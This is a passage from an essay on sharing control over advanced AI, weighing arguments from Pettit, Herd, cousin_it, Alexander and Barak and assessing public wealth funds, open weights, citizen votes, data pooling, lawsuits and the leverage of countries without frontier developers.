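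Democracies also deal less well with slow harms than with sudden ones. According to Myhrvold-Hanssen, 53% of Indian children under five were malnourished more than fifty years after independence, and the press paid little attention because the number hardly changed. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be a slow harm. A vote might protect people from an AI-enabled disaster but do much less about a decline of 1% a year.

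### Pettit's kind master

Mill and Sen argue that people without a say will eventually suffer for it. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the philosopher Philip Pettit defends an older idea that these people have already lost something, even if they never suffer. The Romans thought a slave was unfree because he had a master. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit describes a slave with a kind master. The slave can do as he likes all day, but only because his master lets him.

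Pettit defines domination as being subject to someone's power to interfere in your choices more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it or deceiving you about it. Suppose an employer could fire you for your political opinions but lets everyone speak freely at election time. Pettit says you have latitude but not liberty, because you are speaking with the employer's permission. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even if that power is used kindly.

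Nobody can be completely safe from everyone else, so Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" to judge how much protection is enough. People have enough protection in the choices that matter most, such as where to live and whom to associate with, if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social norms may provide some of this protection, along with law. A person whose income, medical care and news all come from one company's AI would fail the test if the company could cut them off at will, however good its service was.

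Someone who counts only outcomes would answer that unused power does no harm, because if the ruler never interferes and the subjects aren't afraid, their lives go exactly as they would under a constitution. Such a person can still worry about domination, because rulers change their minds and die. But they would value a share of control only as protection against that danger, and would want it only if its drawbacks were smaller than the danger it removes. Pettit thinks a share of control has value even if the danger never comes.

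Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, accepts that being under someone else's power can be bad but thinks the main wrong is being ranked below another person. As Pettit reads him, this inferiority exists only between individual human beings and requires them to register the difference in power, so the stronger person could end it by refusing to use or welcome that power. On this view, a company could not make its users inferior, although its chief executive might. Pettit's idea fits AI developers better, since a company can have unchecked power over people who never meet anyone who works there.

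Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, argues that if domination by a friendly superintelligent AI were bad, it would not be because we were less free, provided the AI tried to give us as much freedom as possible and interfered only for the right reasons. The argument assumes an AI far more benevolent and intelligent than we are. It would support a developer seeking control only if the AI had those qualities and the developer couldn't overrule it. If the AI were obedient, its operators would hold the power, and they are as fallible as the rest of us.

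### Consent and moral uncertainty

Developers expose everyone to some risk, and hardly anyone outside the companies has agreed to it. This seems unfair even if the developers are careful and the outcome is good. We would object to a surgeon who operated without asking, even after a successful operation.

But we all impose small risks on strangers when we drive, and we could do very little if every affected person had a veto. Delay imposes risks too, since people will die waiting for cures that AI might have found. The consent argument therefore supports people's claim to take part in the decision, probably through representatives, but it doesn't settle whether to stop or go faster.

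This claim is strongest where reasonable people want different things. A seriously ill 70-year-old might accept a 5% chance of catastrophe in return for a good chance of a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old would refuse. A developer who chooses the level of risk for both of them has to overrule at least one. Under a fair procedure, at least one may still be overruled, but both get a say and either can try to reopen the question later.

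Another reason to involve several parties is that nobody knows which values are correct. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues against aiming for any particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses would also lock in errors that we can't yet see. He thinks a coalition of democracies building superintelligence would be safer than a single actor doing so.

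Dividing control among more parties does not necessarily improve the expected outcome. Suppose five parties hold different moral views and each independently has a 30% chance of being roughly right. If one party gets all the resources, there is a 30% chance of a very good future. If each gets a fifth, the chance that at least one is right rises to $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%, but each party that is right controls only a fifth of the resources. If value is proportional to resources, the expected value is still 30% of the maximum. Sharing increases it only if a party with the right view can achieve a lot of value with a modest share of resources, or if the parties trade and learn from one another.

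If control is shared, a party that cares about wilderness and one that cares about population could divide the world so that each gets most of what it wants. A party that is wrong may also hear a good argument from one that isn't, which is less likely if the winner has silenced everyone else. As an argument against sharing control, one participant in a discussion with cousin_it suggested that a few powerful people might be better informed than the public, would have fewer people to coordinate, and would perhaps be harder to drive collectively mad with AI propaganda. That is possible, but if propaganda did drive them mad, they would have nobody to pull them back.

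### Whether defense can keep up

Herd's main objection is to giving capable AI to many people. A gun gives its owner a fixed amount of power, but Herd compares an AI that can improve itself and invent weapons to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. If many people have one, somebody will eventually use it to attack. Everyone else would be safe only if defense beat offense in every field, including engineered diseases, drones, hacking and weapons not yet invented, or if someone watched every computer and workshop closely enough to stop attacks in advance. Whoever ran that surveillance would hold the concentrated power that sharing AI was supposed to prevent.

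Winning in "every field" is demanding. If there are 20 kinds of attack and defense has an independent 95% chance of winning against each, its chance of winning against all of them is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

cousin_it replies that the power to threaten the whole world is a moving target, because the world's defenses improve as well. Someone might design a virus in a basement, but someone else's AI could design the cure. Police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and the intelligence agencies' AI could stop a cyberattack. The largest weapons also tend to need large facilities, which a powerful state can find. cousin_it expects small AI to be useful mainly for self-reliance and small-scale resistance.

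Both sides are guessing about technology that doesn't exist. Herd seems right that defense has a timing problem, since a cure designed in an afternoon still has to be manufactured and given to people, while an infection spreads by itself. But Herd's argument also works only if a single failure is fatal. If only one in ten failures were beyond recovery, the chance of avoiding an irrecoverable disaster in the example above would rise from 36% to $0.995^{20}$, or about 90%. The dispute therefore depends on how many attacks would be unrecoverable, and cousin_it concedes that a few might be, such as one using a machine that could destroy the universe from a basement.

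Herd, the leading defender of concentrated power in this debate, would still prefer AI, including today's models, to be widely distributed until models could threaten humanity's existence, and thinks that near-future open models might make the transition safer. Herd also says that a small group in charge of superintelligence would be much better if a democratic process directed it.

### The warning against open AI

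Days after OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* attacked its plan to make its technology available to everyone. Alexander imagined idealists in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolize atomic weapons, so they invented a bomb that anyone could build from Model T Ford parts and sent instructions to every household. A builder who made the smallest mistake would blow up half the world, and in Alexander's story someone did so within a week.

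In the essay's main argument, Dr. Good wants to test AI for years before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes everything as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download the work and skip the tests. Openness therefore lets the most careless person decide how soon AI is switched on. Sutskever accepted much of this a few weeks later. In an email quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that if progress suddenly took off and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe one.

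Alexander agreed that openness made most sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, since the main danger would then be a monopoly. So far, progress has taken years rather than a month and several companies have kept up with one another, which weakens his argument against openness for the AI built to date, though a sudden jump could still come later. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, so a download alone would not be enough. That requirement would stop Dr. Amoral if he had few resources, but not if he ran a large company.

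Alexander also thought people worried too much about monopoly. Microsoft once looked unstoppable, but rivals outcompeted it and governments threatened to break it up. Alexander would have preferred constitutional government to Google taking over the world, but didn't think such a takeover would be nearly as bad as human extinction. Even cousin_it considers rule by a few powerful people better than extinction. However, one of Alexander's reasons for not fearing a monopoly was that a government could restrain it, and citizens have a share of control over governments. Alexander's argument is against publishing the code and, if anything, for keeping the government's power over companies.

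We can write down what someone who counts only outcomes has to compare. Let $c$ be the chance of extinction if a few people control AI and $x$ the increase in that chance from sharing control. If humanity survives, let $a$ be the chance that the few abuse their power, $a'$ the lower chance of abuse when others have a share, and $L$ how bad abuse is as a fraction of how bad extinction is. Sharing is better when

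$$(1-c-x)(1-a'L) > (1-c)(1-aL).$$

Suppose $c$ is 10% and sharing reduces the chance of abuse from 30% to 10%. These numbers are invented.

| How bad abuse is, compared with extinction | Largest increase in extinction risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 10% as bad | 1.8 percentage points |
| 50% as bad | 9.5 points |
| Equally bad | 20 points |

Someone who agrees with Alexander belongs in the first row and should share control only if sharing is very safe. Someone who thinks a bad ruler with permanent power would be nearly as terrible as extinction can accept much more risk. Pettit's argument also raises the threshold. If living without a master adds 5% to the value of a surviving world, the figure in the first row rises from 1.8 to about 6 points. But no plausible value for freedom justifies sharing control if that makes disaster nearly certain.

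### Shares that speed up the race

People who distrust the leading developer may try to get a share of control by building a rival AI, as OpenAI's founders did, but this adds a competitor to the race. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that by publishing its results, OpenAI also made it easier for others to join, including some who might care less about safety. A country that now started its own frontier project out of fear of American companies would face the same objection.

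The effects of openness depend on what a developer shares. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) says that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good. He warns, however, that sharing source code or science could tighten the competition just when advanced AI arrives, so that a team could no longer win while taking any precautions (abstract excerpted in O'Reilly's *Four short links*, 2016). Outsiders who want to check a developer's aims mostly need to know about its goals and safety measures, and seldom need its training code.

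### Barak's case for checks and balances

Some people fear disaster and conclude that the good guys must win the race and then take charge. Boaz Barak (2026), in *All Watched Over*, rejects this even though he works on AI safety. He thinks no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a well-behaved AI, because a model's good personality can't replace the democratic process. He writes that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints.

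Barak also warns that governments have used real threats to take away people's freedom. There were many Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but Barak thinks that in hindsight the loss of liberty wasn't worth it. He compares a plan to centralize power first and decentralize it later to bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule.

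The comparison with Soviet spies doesn't fully answer Herd, because no spy could have killed everyone with a home-made virus, and a society can recover from having been too relaxed about espionage. Barak asks for evidence about both the risks and the safeguards. This is sensible for dangers that first appear in small incidents, but less helpful for a danger whose first clear instance might be one that society can't recover from. He also says that the distribution of power must be built into AI from the start, but he doesn't describe how to do it.

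But the American example does answer one part of Herd's argument. Congress doesn't need an army of its own to restrain the president, because it controls money and passes laws.

### A say without a copy

People can have a share of control over AI without each having an AI that could build weapons. They could vote on the limits a developer puts on its model, or have a representative who must agree before the developer starts a dangerous training run. One commenter on the debate between Herd and cousin_it suggested something similar. Companies already sell access to powerful models while refusing to help with nuclear weapons. The commenter would keep this arrangement but choose the restrictions more democratically and make it much harder for anyone, including the company, to seize the model.

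| Kind of share | Does it need defense to win in every field? | Does it speed up the race? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model for everyone | Yes, if the model can create new weapons | Probably, because more developers can build on it |
| A rival frontier project | Less so, because few people hold the AI | Yes |
| A vote or veto over a developer | No | No, though rivals outside its reach may catch up |

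Herd's surveillance problem and Alexander's careless downloader apply mainly to copies, and the racing objection applies mainly to rivals and published research. None of them is a good reason to refuse the public a vote or a veto. A developer could still object, sometimes correctly, that outsiders would be slow or ignorant, or would block something valuable.

How often shared control leads to mistakes depends on the voting rule. Suppose three independent overseers each object to a harmful decision 70% of the time and wrongly object to a good one 10% of the time. If any of them can veto a decision, only 2.7% of harmful decisions get through, but 27% of good ones are blocked. If blocking takes a majority, less than 3% of good decisions are blocked, but about 22% of harmful ones get through. A single overseer would block 10% of good decisions and let through 30% of harmful ones, so a majority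 of three does better on both counts.

Giving each overseer a veto makes sense when a harmful decision would be permanent and a good one can wait, as with handing an army to an AI that obeys one person. A majority is enough for everyday product decisions, because mistakes are reversible. The overseers would still have to be independent. If the developer chose all three, or they all relied on its account of what the model could do, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and three vetoes might protect the public little better than one.

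## Which kinds of share would last without the developer's goodwill

Independent overseers protect the public only as long as the developer can't dismiss them. Similarly, a company that shares money or access out of goodwill can usually stop. Several proposals would give people a share that is harder to take away, though their supporters mean very different things by "democratizing" AI.

*Democratising AI*, by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, says that people who want to democratise AI may want it to have more users, more developers, a wider distribution of its profits, or more public influence over how it is governed. The paper argues that governance takes precedence, because wider access is good only if the people it affects would choose it. For example, an AI tool that discovers drugs helps mainly pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to find new chemical weapons. If voters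 chose to restrict the tool, more people would have had a say in how it is used, even though fewer would have access to it.

We can judge any share by asking whether the developer can revoke it, whether it grows with the value of AI, whether its holder can block a decision, and whether it makes misuse more likely.

| Kind of share | Can the developer revoke it? | Does it grow with AI's value? | Can its holder block a decision? | Does it add to misuse risk? |
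|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Yes | Yes, while access lasts | No | Some, though the developer can refuse requests |
| Open weights | No, but it can stop publishing new ones | Only if users improve their copy | No | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| Public stake without votes | No, but politicians can divert the money | Yes | No | No |
| Public stake with votes | No | Yes | Yes, with enough votes | No |
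| Public consultation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pooled data | Not what it has yet to obtain | Only if new deals reflect it | Sometimes, if enough people join | No |
| A law | No, but it can lobby for repeal | Only if the law taxes AI | Yes | No |

### Public wealth funds

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would own part of the AI economy and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the U.S. government 5% of the company, and that Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the OpenAI stake at about $42.6 billion. The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI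 courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

Suppose the companies that gave the public a 5% stake were together worth $10 trillion. The stake would be worth $500 billion, or about $1,470 for each of 340 million Americans. At a 5% return, each person would receive about $74 a year. For a 5% stake to pay everyone $1,000 a month, the companies would have to be worth about $1,600 trillion, more than all the wealth in the world today. A 50% stake would pay that much if the companies were worth about $163 trillion.

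Altman once had a bigger idea. As Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, recalls, he suggested an annual tax on very valuable companies, which would hand over shares worth 2.5% of the whole business. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax, each payment would give the fund 2.5% of the company and shrink every existing holding, including the fund's, to 97.5% of its former share. A fund that never sold would then own this fraction after $n$ years:

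$$1 - 0.975^n$$

Under the tax that OpenAI's chief executive had proposed, the accumulated stake would pass 5% in just over two years and reach about 22% after ten. The stake that OpenAI discussed in 2026 therefore equals about two years of that tax.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would make a much larger transfer, taking half the stock of the largest AI companies in one step. His office estimates that a 5% annual payment would come to more than $1,000 per person (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). In a survey that month, about seven in ten Americans supported a transfer of this size, according to Fortune (2026). If the bill passed, the companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional (Congressional Research Service, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes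 in Private AI Firms*, 2026).

The two plans also differ on control. A stake without votes gives the public no say, and 5% of the votes would rarely decide anything. At Anthropic, for example, no buyer of ordinary shares could outvote the founders. Sanders's fund would have voting rights and board seats. With exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholders, but it would need allies to pass its own.

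Seven commissioners would cast those votes. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* objects to how much power they would have, which is fair because four of them could decide how the fund voted at every large AI company. Elected politicians would at least choose them, but an administration that punished Anthropic for its opinions might choose commissioners who would do the same from inside the company.

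The fund could also lose voting power. If the companies reinvested all their profits instead of paying dividends, the fund would have to borrow or sell shares to make its annual payments. Selling 5% of its shares every year would reduce a 50% stake to about 24% in 14 years. To keep control, the fund may therefore have to pay people less at first.

A public stake can even weaken the public's control, because the government would lose money by restraining companies it partly owned. Axios makes this point about decisions to limit a model's release. If blocking a dangerous model cut $1 trillion from the companies' value, a 5% stake would lose $50 billion, or about $147 per American, and a 50% stake would lose ten times that. The Decoder adds that the government would be more likely to bail out OpenAI if it owned part of the company. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign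 wealth fund?* that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A company could offer shares for that reason and still mean well. Lawmakers could reduce the government's conflict of interest by keeping the agency that regulates AI separate from the fund that profits from it.

### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Altman's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The payments depend on the state legislature, not on any oil company's goodwill. The legislature set the 2025 dividend at $1,000 in its budget bill, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

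That was one of the lowest payments in 20 years, according to Fortune (2025), even though the fund held $83 billion. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Release the 2025 Annual Report* describes this as the fund's highest value ever. The fund held over $110,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents and paid out less than 1% of that as dividends. In 2026 the dividend rose to $1,200, including $200 in energy relief, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

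A low dividend does not mean that Alaskans lost the money, because the fund also helps pay for public services and keeps some of its earnings. But a growing fund doesn't guarantee larger checks. Under current law, a simple majority of legislators can spend the fund's earnings reserve. Alaskans can vote those legislators out, so the security of their dividend depends on the security of their democracy.

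Anthropic seems less eager than OpenAI to hand over shares now. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was staying out of the plan. The economic framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let Americans hold stakes in AI companies through existing savings accounts if unemployment reached about 5%. It mentions sovereign wealth funds and wider sharing of equity only as possibilities if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

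Waiting avoids a drastic policy that may turn out to be unnecessary. But if Drago and Laine are right that people lose their leverage when they lose their jobs, those who wait would have little to offer in return for shares. A law passed now could avoid this problem by transferring shares automatically once unemployment or AI profits crossed a threshold. The Windfall Clause, an older proposal that Seger and colleagues discuss, is somewhat similar. A company that signed it would have to donate part of its profits in any year when they exceeded, say, 1% of the world's economic output. Companies could choose whether to sign, but the commitment would then be binding.

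### What an older copy can protect

People who use a model on a company's servers can lose it overnight, as Fable's users did under the export-control order, but nobody can recall open weights. Open models are also fairly close to the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones.

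A three-month-old copy of a model protects people well against losing a service. If a company tripled its prices, cut off a country or trained its next model to favor one political party, a hospital or newspaper with its own copy could carry on as before. It would need computers to run the model, but could rent them from many suppliers or share them with others.

An older copy offers less protection against someone who uses a newer model to attack or outcompete its owner, especially when progress is fast. As a crude illustration, if AI's usefulness doubles every six months, a model three months behind is about 71% as useful as the best one. If AI research speeds up until usefulness doubles every month, a model three months behind is only 12.5% as useful. This comparison leaves out any stronger models that developers keep for themselves.

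The gap stays at three months only if somebody keeps publishing new open models. The best open model in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so people who used open weights to avoid depending on American developers' goodwill depended on Moonshot's for their next upgrade. A government or a group of universities could fund open models instead, but it would have to pay to train each new model.

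*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) raises another doubt about open weights. Even if everyone had the same model, the people with the most capital could do the most with it. A student and an investment bank might both download a model that finds profitable inventions, but the bank could run a million copies and build factories to make what they invent. Open weights therefore spread the ability to use AI more evenly than the gains from it.

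Released weights also make it harder to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. How much this matters depends on whether defense can keep up, which Herd and cousin_it dispute. But withholding weights or code does not always help. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta once gave the weights of LLaMA only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them a week later. Google withheld the code for an image-generation technique because people might misuse it, and one person reproduced the technique in 11 days. A developer that sincerely promises to restrict access may still fail to do so.

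### Asking the public what AI should do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both experimented with giving the public a say. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of finding out how people want AI to behave, ranging from deliberative polls to community groups that looked for a model's faults. The teams could only advise, and the Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, complains that their work had no connection to OpenAI's main decisions about releasing models.

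Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a representative sample of Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants wanted AI to "say when it doesn't know" and to "be controlled and have limits", for example. The results influenced part of the model's training, so people outside the company shaped how it behaved. But they had no say over whether to build it, how fast to go or who could buy it, and Anthropic had no duty to use their answers again.

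The Odyssean Institute thinks vague statements such as "AI should be controlled and have limits" show that the organizers explained too little about language models. That may be so, although it is also reasonable to want control and limits. The participants could not say who should control AI, which mattered more than the wording of the rule.

Andrew Hall, a political economist writing in VentureBeat in 2024, argues for binding votes. Users would earn tokens that they could spend on AI services or use to vote on a model's basic limits. They could lend their votes to experts, who would have to explain their choices in public. A constitution would state which questions users could decide and when the company could veto them. Hall said at the time that no technology platform had tried a real voting system of this kind. He thinks one-off assemblies are too weak because their members have little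 at stake and never build experience.

Tying votes to tokens would give people a reason to take part, but it would also favor heavy users. A company that spent millions on AI could have more votes than a town, and a translator who lost her job to AI might have none. Seger and colleagues describe a fairer method, in which organizers choose a representative group by lottery, give its members information and time, and let them decide. Neither method creates a lasting share of control if the company can cancel it. The company would need to sign a contract that someone else could enforce, or the law would have to require the process.

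Even a binding vote can be a bad idea if people vote on the wrong things. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley distinguishes pluralist democracy, which gives people with different values some control without letting them dominate one another, from homogenizing democracy, which imposes the majority's values on everybody. In a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, the Muslims might never get a mosque if residents could vote on every building.

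Masley expects the same problem if people vote on what chatbots believe. In one poll, more Americans had a positive opinion of Jefferson Davis, who led the slaveholding Confederacy, than a negative one. A chatbot that copied the average American would also be unsure about evolution. Masley would rather have communities with very different views build their own models.

This is a good argument against letting a majority write a chatbot's opinions, but not against public control of shared dangers. Masley accepts that people should have a democratic say over whether their neighbors can get nuclear weapons, and over AI that threatens to concentrate power. A Muslim and a Catholic can use different chatbots, but an AI-enabled coup would affect them both. Votes therefore make the most sense on questions such as whether a developer may automate its own research or sell AI soldiers.

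Companies may also dislike the people they would have to share power with. In an interview Masley quotes, DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman describes a later Google ethics board that had nine outside members and no legal power to block anything. Some people objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her remarks about gay and transgender people. Three other members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. Suleyman says this frightened Google's parent company away from DeepMind's plan for legal independence. If an advisory board collapsed after a dispute over one conservative member, a board that represented the world's population would have little chance of lasting inside a company that could dissolve it.

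### Withholding data

People can also gain a share of control by holding something developers need. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, scientists, artists and ordinary users pool their data and bargain over it through representatives they trust. They could ask for payment, reports on how the company uses the data, or limits on what the resulting AI may do. Such a limit would give them a share of control for as long as the contract lasted.

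Individuals have almost no power over a developer when they withhold their data, because information is so easy to copy. Suppose ten publishers each own a tenth of the medical research that a developer wants, and the developer can manage with 70% of it. If up to three publishers refuse to sell, the developer still has enough. If a fourth joins them, the developer has to negotiate. But each publisher would prefer to sell its own data while the others hold out, and their agreement may count as an illegal cartel under competition law. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators to state that such groups are legal.

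The plan comes late because developers have already copied much of the public internet, and nobody can easily make a trained model forget it. New data still matters, especially in fields such as medicine and news where facts change, but this leverage will decline if AI learns mostly from its own experiments or from AI-generated data. So far, the proposal offers a way to organize, but Vincent and colleagues don't cite any agreement that has limited what a frontier developer may do.

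### Letters, ballots, lawsuits and bills

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the U.S. government to support an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, under a very similar title. The letter may have made it easier for a chief executive to say this in public, but it committed nobody to anything, and the signatories kept working. When OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back in 2023, they threatened to leave, which gave them far more power than a request would have.

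Local voters have had more direct effects. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states on November 3, nearly all of which went against data centers. These votes restrict construction whatever the developers intend. Opponents worried about utility bills, water and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence of who voters think should control AI.

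A town can refuse a building, but it can't stop a training run, because the company can build elsewhere. If a company needs five sites and considers 20 towns, each with an independent 70% chance of refusing, it still has about a 76% chance of finding enough willing towns. Local refusals can raise costs and cause delays, but they would need to spread very widely to limit AI itself. Masley would add that the many people who want to use AI, most of whom live elsewhere, should also count in these decisions.

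A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on November 12 could reach further. Nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. The suit did not stop the companies' work in its first month. Even if it fails, it could force the companies to disclose documents, as Musk's lawsuit did.

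Congress could do the most but has so far done little. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover models people already use. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. Either ban would let the public stop a developer even if it was certain its intentions were good, but only inside the United States.

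### Countries without a leading developer

Most people live in countries that don't have a frontier developer, and they can't vote for the governments that regulate one. Sanders's fund would pay Americans, although people everywhere wrote the text and made the pictures that AI learns from. A Brazilian who loses her job to an American model would have no claim on the fund. Countries without a frontier developer need bargaining power, and some have more than others.

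Countries that control a hard-to-replace part of the supply chain have the strongest position. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. In principle, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could make exports conditional on outside inspections or guaranteed access to AI. But both depend on the United States for their defense, and threatening to withhold exports would give every customer a reason to develop a substitute. Their leverage may be more useful for joining negotiations than for stopping a developer.

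Countries with cheap electricity and plenty of land could host data centers and ask for more than rent, such as a fixed share of the computing power for their own hospitals and universities. A government can also inspect or shut down computers on its territory, which gives it a share of control that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. But a shutdown would do the company little harm if it could move its work to another country within a week.

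Other countries can bargain with access to their customers. A country that provides 1% of a developer's revenue can't ask for much, since the developer might leave. Twenty such countries with common rules would provide 20% of its revenue, and few companies would give that up to avoid an audit. The European Union already negotiates as one market. Vincent and colleagues warn that coordinating regulation across borders is difficult, and each country would be tempted to make a private deal for better access.

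Governments can also pay for alternatives. According to the Congressional Research Service, Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026, partly to depend less on foreign AI. That is far less than the roughly $600 billion the service expects companies to invest in AI in the United States that year. Several countries could achieve more by working together. More than 1,000 volunteers from around the world built BLOOM, an earlier language model that worked in 46 languages, with money from the French government. A shared open model of this kind would probably be less capable than the leading models, but a country that could run it on its own computers would have an alternative when it negotiated with a leading developer.
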